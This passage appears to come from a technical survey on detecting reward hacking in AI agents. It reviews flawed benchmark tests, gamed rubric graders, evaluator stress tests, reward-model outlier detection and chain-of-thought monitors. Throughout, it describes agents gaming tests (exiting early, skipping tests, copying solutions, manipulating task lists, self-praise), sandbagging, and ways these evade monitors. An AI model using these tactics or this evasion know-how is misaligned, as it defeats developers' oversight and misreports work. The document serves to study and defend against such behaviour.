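It is even harder to have this certainty about a customer's task. Zhong and colleagues know that a pass is wrong because they broke the test themselves, and Roth and colleagues know which file is forbidden because they put it there. A customer who asks for a payroll program has not knowingly asked for anything impossible, and a program that passes their tests may be what they wanted. The customer could plant a decoy folder and learn something about the agent if it opened the files, but if the agent left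 the folder alone, they still wouldn't know whether the payroll was right.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

Hidden tests can be wrong as well as incomplete. If the person writing the leap-year tests wrongly believes that 2000 was not a leap year, the tests will flag the correct program and pass the one that omits the 400-year rule.

Many errors of this kind turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had already vetted. Each problem's hidden tests come from the change that the project's maintainers accepted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

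In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. The tests for one problem import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't specify. For one problem, the original code change fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

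OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and these are the most likely to have bad tests, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems in the audit are about 16% of the full 500, even if all the other problems are sound.

Bad tests also make some passes suspicious. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description left out. This accidentally made the problem similar to an ImpossibleBench task, because a model could hardly pass by following the description alone. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Although the tests were hidden while it worked, it had seen information about the answer in training.

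OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

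This audit also counted overly lenient tests, which produce accepted errors by letting incomplete work pass. Leniency was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed lenient tests elsewhere in the benchmark.

When hacks are rare, false alarms from overly strict tests can far outnumber true ones, as they can with a judge model. If one solution in 100 is a hack and the rest are correct, hidden tests that catch every hack but also reject a tenth of the correct solutions will produce about ten false alarms in every eleven.

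The scoring software can also be faulty, even when the reference answers are right. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. To score a run, the benchmark carries out the reference solution on the customer database and compares the result with what the agent did. It then leaves the database in the reference state. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again. Chen's software did read it again and so compared the reference solution with itself, which meant that an agent could pass the database check by saying goodbye without changing anything.

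Chen replayed 4,320 recorded runs on a clean database, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop varied between the four agents, and the one that had scored highest fell to third.

Chen introduced seven kinds of defect into the scoring code to test whether simple, routine checks would catch such faults. For example, scoring a run twice must give the same answer, a run in which the agent achieves nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. In 57 cases the defect measurably changed how the scorer behaved, and the checks caught 54 of them. The three misses were the same defect in three settings, where the scorer suppressed its own error message and the check for errors was therefore marked as not applicable. Chen invented all the defects, so the result is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the checks would find.

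### Hidden tests on a real task

A customer with a written specification can use hidden tests much as a benchmark does. Someone writes extra tests from the specification, keeps them out of the agent's reach and runs them at the end. As in Chen's checks, the tests should reject an empty program and accept an older working version if one exists.

The customer can run a metamorphic test without knowing which years are leap years. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so the test checks that the function gives the same result for any year and the year 400 later. The lookup table fails because it returns "true" for 2024 and "false" for 2424. The program with an exception for 1900 also fails, because it returns "false" for 1900 and "true" for 2300. The program that omits the 400-year rule passes, because it is wrong about both 2000 and 2400. This test separates the hacks from the honest mistake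 better than the hidden tests did.

Hidden tests only work while they stay hidden. If the customer reports a failed hidden test and asks the agent to try again, the agent then knows about that test and can write a special case for it. The agent may also find the answer elsewhere. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that the agent retrieved existing solution material in 4.3% of attempts at the team's training tasks. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. A copied solution can pass both visible and hidden tests, in which case comparing the two results does not reveal the copying.

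The customer should also run the hidden tests on a clean machine. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up a software project with a missing dependency, a package that the project relies on. The tests passed only because the agents had made a replacement for the package. Hidden tests run on the same machine might pass for the same reason. Agents replaced missing packages less often when told not to, but they still sometimes did it.

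A team that already has a test suite can hold part of it back before the agent starts. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Showing the agent more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but broader visible tests widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

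Even a good set of hidden tests covers only the cases its writer thought of. Zhao and colleagues treat the hidden pass rate as R* in their formula, but they concede that a small gap does not prove a program correct. Hidden tests are useful in practice because a bad result gives the customer a specific failure to investigate.

Many customers have no specification beyond a sentence or two. *The Verification Horizon* argues that people often cannot say everything they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. The Qwen Team therefore also collects users' reactions during real work and trains on them. These reactions have an advantage over a test suite because they come from the person who knows what was wanted, but they come only after the user has the program, and they cover only the faults the user notices.

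If the agent has already seen every test and nobody can write another, there is no gap to measure. A language model can generate new tests, but if it works only from the old ones, it has no further information about what the customer wanted. As in the proof about verifiers, the customer then has a list of passes that fits both a correct program and a hacked one. They can still read the code or have another model read it. A 2,900-line table of stored outputs is obvious to anyone who opens the file, but the exception for 1900 takes up one line, and a reader who only partly remembers the rule about centuries might mistake it for careful handling of an edge case.

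## Detecting a gamed evaluator when the true score is withheld

Nobody can write an automated test for a condolence letter or for advice about chest pain. For answers like these, developers often give a language model a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and use its grades as the training reward. The model being trained can then exploit any quirk in the grading. If the grader gives slightly higher marks to answers that end by declaring how thorough they are, training will produce answers that end that way.

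This kind of hacking is hard to study because researchers don't know which quirks their grader has and can't tell at which training step the model began to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids both problems by deliberately planting a quirk in the grader.

### Planting a bias and dating the hack

The experiment used two judges, both running on the same language model. One graded each answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other looked for a single planted feature and returned b = 1 if it found it and b = 0 if it didn't. The training reward was

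J_biased = J_unbiased + 0.5 × b,

so an answer with a clean score of 0.6 earned 1.1 if it also contained the feature.

The researchers planted four kinds of bias: towards particular words or phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts, one about following detailed instructions and one about health, with one planted bias in each run. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on the instruction prompts and format on the health prompts, where the researchers suspect the feature was too rare in ordinary answers for the model to discover it in time.

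The hacks made the model perform worse. Training on the health prompts without a planted bias raised its score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

To date the start of each hack, the researchers tracked the average gap between J_biased and J_unbiased, and the share of top-scoring answers that showed the planted feature. They defined the onset as the first step at which both measures had passed their thresholds, for example a gap of 0.10 and a share of 20%. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, using the most common onset step as the reference and the earliest and latest as the interval. Self-praise on the instruction prompts began at step 478, with an interval from 478 to 492. The format hack on the same prompts began at step 301, but its interval ran to 443 because the format spread slowly.

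Mistakes by the clean judge hardly affect these dates, because subtracting J_unbiased from J_biased cancels the clean score and leaves 0.5 × b. A gap of 0.10 therefore means only that a fifth of the answers earned the bonus. The onset marks when the planted feature became common, which need not be when answers got worse. The clean judge helped to decide which answers counted as top-scoring, but it served mainly to show that quality had levelled off or fallen.

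The researchers also checked both measures by hand. Five of them labelled 120 answers for the planted feature without knowing which training step each answer came from, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the labels on average. Two of them graded answers from 24 training steps, and their grades differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Searching the log without the clean score

The researchers removed the clean score, the bonus and the onset dates from each training log before giving it to the detectors. This left roughly the information a developer has in practice.

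Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language model that investigates the log with four groups of tools:

- **Inspect** tools read answers from chosen steps.
- **Analyze** tools check for known signs of hacking, such as words that become associated with high scores.
- **Compute** tools run Python programs that the agent writes.
- **Reason** tools record hypotheses and issue an alert with a step number and supporting evidence.

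In one health run, the agent sampled answers from early, middle and late training and noticed that the later ones tended to end by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It counted the phrase at various steps, narrowed the search to where the count rose, and dated the start of the hack to step 91, the same as the reference date. In another run, an early version of the agent built on a different model mainly compared the first and last checkpoints (saved versions of the model being trained). It dated the start of the hack to the last step, 631, when the hack had actually begun at step 116.

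The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, running on four models, and with two fixed monitors. Each fixed monitor read the model's reasoning and answers in three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows each detector's total error over the six runs, measured in training steps.

| Detector | Distance from the reference date | Distance outside the interval | Runs missed |
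|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor without the reward | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with the reward | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

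The best detector was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Claude Code with the same underlying model was off by 33, so the search procedure accounts for part of the agent's advantage. The fixed monitors probably did badly because they judged each checkpoint on its own. One friendly closing line is harmless, and a reader can see the hack only by comparing early answers with late ones.

The design is sound because it uses the true score only after a detector has given its answer, whereas in Polynomaly the true score had already influenced the choice of trusted policies. The errors in the table therefore measure what a detector can work out from the log alone.

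This success doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, which treats answers as strings without meaning. The detection agent reads the answers as language, and its underlying model already contains the knowledge that praising an answer doesn't improve it.

The evaluation does not measure false alarms. Every run in it contained a hack, so a program that flagged every log would also have missed none. Two runs without hacking were available, but the paper reports no detector results for them. The detectors also read finished logs, so it is unknown how accurately they could warn a developer at step 500, with only the first 500 steps to read.

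An accurate date can also come with a wrong explanation. In the health run with self-praise, one version of the agent gave a date only one step off but named a formatting template as the cause. A developer who acted on that alert might rewrite the rubric's formatting rules and leave the reward for self-praise in place.

### From planted biases to unknown ones

The planted biases were unusually easy to detect. Each run had only one bias, which added the same large bonus every time and left a visible mark in the text. If a grader instead gives high marks to confident but wrong dosages, there is no phrase to count, and a detector would need medical knowledge to notice the problem. The researchers concede that their successful cases mainly involve shortcuts with visible traces, and they left combinations of biases for later work.

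The "unbiased" judge is also a language model with its own quirks, and is called unbiased only because nobody added a bonus to its score. If training exploited one of those quirks, the unbiased score would rise and the experiment would count the change as an improvement. A detector that noticed this second hack would lose marks for reporting it. For instance, Claude Code with Claude Opus dated the format hack to step 121, which was 180 steps before the reference date, and cited padding in the layout. That date is probably a mistake, but the experiment cannot rule out that the detector had found a real flaw in the unbiased judge.

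The model exploited planted features sooner when they were more strongly associated with good answers early in training, a pattern that may carry over to real graders. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 training steps as the odds ratio of a feature appearing in good answers versus poor ones. On the instruction prompts, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the model exploited them in that order, at steps 116, 301 and 478. The health runs followed the same pattern, although six runs is a small sample.

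If the pattern holds more widely, the first quirk that a model exploits will tend to be one that good answers already share. This would make gaming hard to detect, because a developer can easily mistake the quirk's spread for progress.

### Stopping on a plateau or on an outside score

Using an agent to read logs costs about five cents per run for the best version, while monitoring the training loss, the number that the training algorithm tries to reduce, costs nothing extra. Companies that rent out processors for fine-tuning would like a signal of this kind, because a run that has passed its best point wastes hardware that another customer could use.

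*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a platform with 200 jobs. Four-fifths of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and about 60% of those were hacking. One rule stopped a job when its loss had improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It caught 38.3% of the hacking jobs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Only 57% of the jobs it stopped were hacking, the same share as a crude rule that stopped every reinforcement-learning job halfway through.

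The loss signal could hardly distinguish hacking runs from healthy ones in this test, because Zhang and colleagues generated the training curves themselves and made the loss level off between 50% and 70% of the way through both kinds of run. The result illustrates why a plateau is ambiguous, but it doesn't measure how often the rule would fail on real training runs.

The EvalStop rule uses feedback from outside the training loop, such as the model's score on a held-out benchmark. It checks this feedback after every 15% of training and stops training after two declines in a row. If the readings are 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.67, it stops at the fifth and keeps the version that scored 0.70. In the simulation, it caught 99.3% of the hacking runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones.

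The number of declines and the spacing of the readings both matter. Stopping after a single decline ended 127 jobs instead of 93, because noise alone can cause one low reading. Requiring four declines ended only two jobs, since a run that peaks 65% of the way through has few readings left after the peak. Readings every 30% of training came too late to save much.

Whether the outside score amounts to an oracle depends on where it comes from. In the simulator it nearly is one, because a hacking run is defined as one whose evaluation score rises to a peak and then falls, and EvalStop uses that same score with some noise added. EvalStop's accuracy there therefore mainly measures how much noise it can tolerate. When the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.12, precision (the share of stopped jobs that were hacking) fell from 100% to 81%, and the share of hacking runs caught fell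 from 100% to 70%.

On a real platform, the outside score is a second proxy that training doesn't directly optimise. EvalStop needs only a few readings of it per run, so a developer could use a more careful evaluation than the one used as the reward. But EvalStop works only if that evaluation catches failures the reward misses.

In the rubric study, the model trained on the instruction prompts with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, a benchmark of verifiable instructions, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suspect that some of the hacks suited that evaluator's preferences. A platform that used Arena-Hard as its outside feedback could have kept the hacked model and discarded the better one.

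### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

A developer without a trustworthy outside score can still test whether the grader is consistent. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) rewrite an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, such as turning bullet points into paragraphs, and check whether the score changes. This is analogous to metamorphic testing of programs.

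The stress test makes five rewrites that change the form and keep the content, and five that keep the form but paraphrase the content or reduce it to its key points. Let Δ_form be the answer's score minus the average score of the first five, and Δ_content its score minus the average of the second five. The test then computes

G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. It flags the answer if G exceeds a threshold, which Akter and colleagues set at 0.6 using answers that people had labelled.

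Suppose an answer full of headings and bullet points scores 8.0 out of 10. It averages 6.5 when rewritten as plain paragraphs and 7.5 when its content is reworded. Then Δ_form is 1.5, Δ_content is 0.5 and G is 0.75, so the test flags the answer. A second answer also scores 8.0, but it averages 7.8 as plain paragraphs and 7.2 with its content reworded, so its G is 0.2 and it passes.

The ratio ignores the size of the effect, so changes of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.75. G is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when a score change is negative. In the paper's own example of a gamed answer, Δ_form is 0.31 and Δ_content is −0.12, which gives a G of about 1.6. If Δ_content had been −0.40, G would have been about −3.4 and the answer would have passed the test. Anyone who uses the method needs a separate rule for negative changes.

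Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 human-labelled pairs of responses from four tasks, including summarising and answering long questions. The full system combines the stress test with a check on the model's reasoning and a tracker that compares the grader's scores with human scores. The paper's headline precision is 74.2%, and its headline recall (the share of gamed answers caught) is 78.6%. These match the results for the best of eight combinations of task and grader, so they can't be the average of all eight. Other tables give 71.7% and 75.2%, which fit the eight individual results much better.

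With those lower figures, and with 17% of answers gamed as in the study, the system would raise about 180 alarms per 1,000 answers. Roughly 130 would be correct and 50 false, and the system would miss about 40 gamed answers. Removing the stress test lowers the system's F-1 score only from 0.734 to 0.694, so much of its performance comes from the other two detectors.

The stress test held up when Akter and colleagues tried kinds of rewriting they had not used to tune it, such as reordering sentences or making formal prose casual. With the threshold unchanged, its F1 score fell only to 0.709.

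### How the test checks for the same meaning

No theorem guarantees that two paragraphs mean the same thing, as one does for the sine relation, so Akter and colleagues check this with two other language models. One converts each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists must exceed 0.85 out of 1. The other estimates the probability that each text follows from the other, which must exceed 0.7 in both directions. About 94% of the rewrites that change form passed, as did 92% of those that change content. People who checked samples of the rewrites judged about 87% equivalent to the original.

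Looser checks let through rewrites that change the content, in which case the grader's score should change too. With lower cut-offs, the false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 14.8%. Stricter cut-offs reduced it to 3.1%, but recall fell from 78.6% to 71.3%. In 23 cases, both models accepted a rewrite although people saw a change in meaning, and the gaming score for those cases was only weakly related to the human labels. Most failures of the checks involved heavily condensed summaries.

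The method therefore still needs an oracle, but for an easier question. A reader who can't tell whether a paragraph about insulin is correct may still be able to tell whether two versions of it make the same claims. People can audit that judgement with little effort, unlike the medical advice itself.

The other assumption, that form doesn't matter, is sometimes false. Numbered steps make instructions for a defibrillator easier to follow, so a fair grader might well mark down a version written as one long paragraph. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that added headings can be a real improvement, and they give this as the reason their system was less accurate on instruction following than on summaries.

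### Exploits that survive a rewrite

Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples each of confident false claims, flattering agreement with the user and made-up citations. The stress test caught 14%, 12% and 18% of them, respectively. The rest passed because changing bullet points to paragraphs leaves a flaw such as an invented citation in place. A program that always returns 0 passes the sine test for the same reason.

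The full system caught between 71% and 75% of these examples, mostly through the tracker that compares the grader's scores with human scores. That tracker needs fresh human scores to show whether the grader still agrees with people, although the paper describes its monitoring as needing no additional human labels after an initial calibration. The part of the system that catches false claims therefore depends on an oracle, and a developer who relies on it has to keep collecting human judgements.

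The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and other small test environments. These figures are weak evidence about stress tests, because they come from six detectors that, as described, don't rewrite or perturb anything. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported identical figures for the same six detectors.

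Two of the six detectors take the true reward as an input. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its normal value, and the other tracks the correlation between the two rewards. Removing either of these detectors reduced accuracy more than removing any of the other four.

A model can also learn to evade the stress test. When Akter and colleagues trained models to keep gaming the grader while staying stable under rewrites, detection precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%. Developers could accidentally create similar pressure by using the test during training. In one experiment, alarms during training triggered a penalty on the exploited format, a change of grader or the removal of suspect answers, and the trained model's win rate in human comparisons rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. But a penalty that applies only to exploits the test can detect doesn't reduce the reward for made-up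 citations, which the test misses.

### Outliers inside a reward model

A developer can also look at how the reward model represents answers internally, instead of rewriting them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training favours numbers that predict which of two responses people preferred, and penalises any other information about the text. Ideally, the compression discards irrelevant features such as length.

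Miao and colleagues then compare two sets of responses in this compressed space, one from before reinforcement learning, when the model had only been trained on examples of good answers, and one from after. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that hacked responses lay far outside the first set, while normal responses stayed close to it.

One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a response lies from the original responses, accounting for how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose the space has two independent dimensions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response 3 units from the centre along the first dimension has a squared distance of (3/2)² = 2.25, while one 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16. If the original responses follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a squared distance above 9.21.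 With that threshold, the detector flags the second response and passes the first.

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of responses that are flagged. A developer can track it during training and stop when it rises. It should be about 1% even without hacking, because the cut-off is set to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

The detector needs no correctness labels when it runs, but it depends on earlier human judgements. The compressed space is learned from human preferences between pairs of responses, and a consistent bias in those preferences would survive the compression. The evidence that outliers are hacks also depends on labels, because Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the hacked responses. A hack that GPT-4 missed would count as a normal response in that comparison.

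Miao and colleagues treat the model before reinforcement learning as a trusted policy, so the method, like Polynomaly's detectors, can mistake a large improvement for a hack. The compression reduces this problem only to the extent that it discards harmless differences. The method would not flag bad behaviour that the earlier model already showed, because it uses that model as the standard of comparison.

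A subtler risk comes from using the same model for the detector and the reward. If the reward model cannot distinguish a real citation from an invented one, it may give answers containing either the same score and nearly the same internal representation. Answers with invented citations would then fall among the normal responses, and the outlier count would not change however often the policy produced them.

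## Monitors that read an agent's reasoning and internal signals

The leap-year program's exception for 1900 would no longer look like careful work if the agent had first written, "The test fails unless 1900 returns false, so I'll add an exception." Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a second language model, reads this text and flags signs of cheating.

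A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and internal signals looks for signs that the agent knows it is taking a shortcut. It does not check whether the program is right, so it can run on tasks for which nobody has hidden tests. However, it misses accepted errors that the agent doesn't know about. For example, an agent that forgets the 400-year rule for leap years writes sincere reasoning, and a good monitor should let it pass.

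### Two assumptions in place of the truth

This substitution works only if the reasoning reflects what caused the action and the monitor can recognise a shortcut described in it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) expresses both assumptions mathematically.

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the fact of whether the output is a hack. An ideal reader of the prompt and the reasoning is more accurate than an ideal reader of the prompt alone by at most

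√(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y beyond what the prompt reveals. If an agent would write the same derivation whether or not it had copied the answer, I is zero and reading the reasoning doesn't help anyone predict Y.

This condition is slightly weaker than the first assumption, because reasoning can be informative without causing the behaviour. An agent that mentions skipping the tests only after deciding to do so reveals the hack just as clearly. But the reasoning has to be informative about the hack in particular, since it could determine an answer's wording in detail without revealing whether the answer is a hack.

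Real monitors fall short of the ideal reader in two ways. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the agent's output from its reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly it judges whether a given output is a hack. Anwar and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy is at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

Errors totalling only 0.02 could therefore cause a loss of 20 percentage points. Measuring the elicitation error requires a reliable judge of which outputs are hacks, which is the oracle that the monitor was meant to replace.

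### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported a test of such a monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used GPT-4o to watch a stronger model as it trained on coding tasks. GPT-4o had no special training for this, only a prompt telling it to look for attempts to fake or skip the tests.

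The agent had found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that skipped tests. Both left a distinctive string in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and use the results as ground truth.

| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
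| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

This ground truth covers only two hacks that the researchers already knew about. The monitor also flagged others, including one in which an agent decompiled a leftover file containing the reference solution. Nobody could count the hacks that both the monitor and the researchers missed. Baker and colleagues report only that they have come across few that the monitor missed.

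Other evidence suggests that the reasoning matters less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT in October 2025 because it had no ground truth for checking its own monitors. MALT holds 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, of which people reviewed 2,690. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, meaning it would score a random hack above a random benign run 96% of the time. When METR set the threshold so that 5% of benign runs raised an alarm, the best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs. When hacks are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate is workable only where people can review the alarms.

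Access to the reasoning made little difference to these results for reward hacking but mattered far more for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's code, whereas sandbagging may leave no trace there.

METR's search method may also have contributed. METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used a model to help sort transcripts. A hack with an ordinary score and innocent wording was unlikely to enter the dataset, so the dataset favours hacks that are easy to recognise. MALT contains only 103 transcripts of unprompted reward hacking, and METR warns that they lack diversity.

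Results on a third dataset, Terminal-Wrench, fall between these two. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites the dataset's own figures for language-model judges. At a 5% false-positive rate, the judges caught 62% of hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when the reasoning text was blank. The agents had been instructed to hack, and another model had rewritten their reasoning to remove any mention of those instructions. The paper's filter, tuned to flag too much rather than too little, still flagged such mentions in 34% of the rewritten transcripts. Some of the judges' advantage from seeing the reasoning may therefore come from the remaining mentions.

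Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector. Its AUROC was 0.95 on full transcripts but fell to 0.62 when they removed the reasoning, so it had mostly learned to recognise the wording of hacking agents' reasoning. A second version trained on actions alone reached 0.76. The actions therefore contain some evidence of hacking, but this detector was much less able to use it.

### How accuracy changes between datasets

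A developer choosing a monitor needs to know whether a good result on one dataset will hold on another. In *RH-Detect* (October 2026), Quan, Opryshko and colleagues converted eleven public datasets to a common format and tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. The best AUROC over all the examples was 0.962, close to METR's figure.

That figure combines sources with very different results. Two of the six datasets, MALT and one from the company Patronus, consist of long transcripts in which agents use tools over many turns. The table gives accuracy at the same alarm threshold for the five models that Quan and colleagues could test on every dataset.

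| Monitor | Four other datasets | MALT and Patronus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The four stronger monitors scored 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on the agent transcripts. The share of hacks they caught fell further, by about 25 to 28 points. Transcripts from coding agents in real use are much more like these than like the short question-and-answer examples elsewhere in the benchmark. GPT-5 Nano did better on the agent transcripts, but it flagged 35% of the honest examples overall.

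The cause of the drop is unclear because transcript length, the kinds of hack and labelling methods all change together. Quan and colleagues also took their labels from the original datasets, so a carelessly labelled dataset would look like a difficult one.

With the reasoning removed from the transcripts, the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, GPT-5 Nano's stayed the same, and that of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.779 to 0.849. Developers therefore can't assume that a monitor works better with more text, and have to test each model with the input it will receive.

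Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B as a monitor on five datasets and tested it on the sixth. Training raised its average AUROC in five of the six combinations but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 in the other. A team with only unlabelled transcripts from its own agents would not know whether training had improved its monitor or made it worse.

### Hacks and honest failures with the same score

Any monitor will find it hard to tell honest failures from hacks, because both can leave the same gap between score and actual performance. *SpecBench* counted both as hacking when it compared visible and hidden tests. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) built a task to separate them.

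An agent has to match customers' orders with delivery records, enter the quantities and mark each order complete. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. Its true progress is the share of required orders with a correct entry. The table shows three scripted runs with six required orders.

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Counterfactual score |
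|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders, three of them wrongly, and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Entered three orders correctly and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entered three orders correctly and removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three runs have a gap of 0.5, so no threshold on the gap can separate the first from the others, but the counterfactual score can. Kezendirane computes this score by replaying the run, undoing the manipulation in the final state and recalculating the visible score. In the third run, putting the three missing orders back on the list lowers the score from 3 out of 3 to 3 out of 6. The first run contains mistakes but no manipulation, so there is nothing to undo and the score stays at 1.0.

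Calculating the counterfactual score requires the simulator's own record of which orders the task included and which delivery records belong to each, along with a list of the manipulations to undo. A company with such a record could check the agent's entries directly. The score can therefore label test cases for monitors, but it cannot serve as a monitor on unfamiliar work. The label describes only behaviour, so an agent that removes orders from the list because it is confused gets the same label as one that does so to cheat.

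Kezendirane then gave monitors the agent's final report and a log of its actions, without any private reasoning, so the experiment mainly tests whether a monitor can recognise a visible shortcut. The 60 runs included 14 attempts at manipulation and 35 honest failures. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters caught 4 of the attempts and flagged none of the honest failures. With a different prompt, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. These rates are rough because there were so few manipulated runs. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure, because its rules described exactly the two manipulations in the test.

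By contrast, Gemini flagged none of 25 runs that used a third manipulation, which neither the rules nor the prompts described. An agent that has completed two of four required orders, for a score of 0.5, can add two unrelated orders to the list and complete those too. This raises its score to 4 out of 6, or 0.67, without any progress on the task. Most of Gemini's explanations mentioned the extra orders but did not call them manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, this is an elicitation error, because Gemini had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

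The 8-billion-parameter model flagged all 25 runs. When it saw only the report and the log, it flagged none of 25 honest failures. But every explanation it gave falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list. Such an alarm can be useful, but an engineer who checked the explanation would find it false and might well dismiss the alarm.

### Measuring reasoning effort

A monitor that reads the words can do little when the agent's reasoning looks sound but did not produce the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use a different sign of a shortcut, which is that it usually takes less effort than the real task. Their method, TRACE (no relation to the Patronus dataset, which has the same name), measures how early in the reasoning the model could already have passed the verifier:

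1. Take a finished chain of thought and cut it off at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. At each point, force the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers.
3. Record the share of these answers that the verifier accepts.
4. Plot this share against the percentage of reasoning used. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.

Suppose a model copies an answer leaked in the problem, and its reasoning is cut off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. It might pass 80% of the time at the 0% cutoff and every time at the others, so the area under the pass-rate curve is about 0.98. A model that has to work the problem out might pass 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time, for an area of about 0.28.

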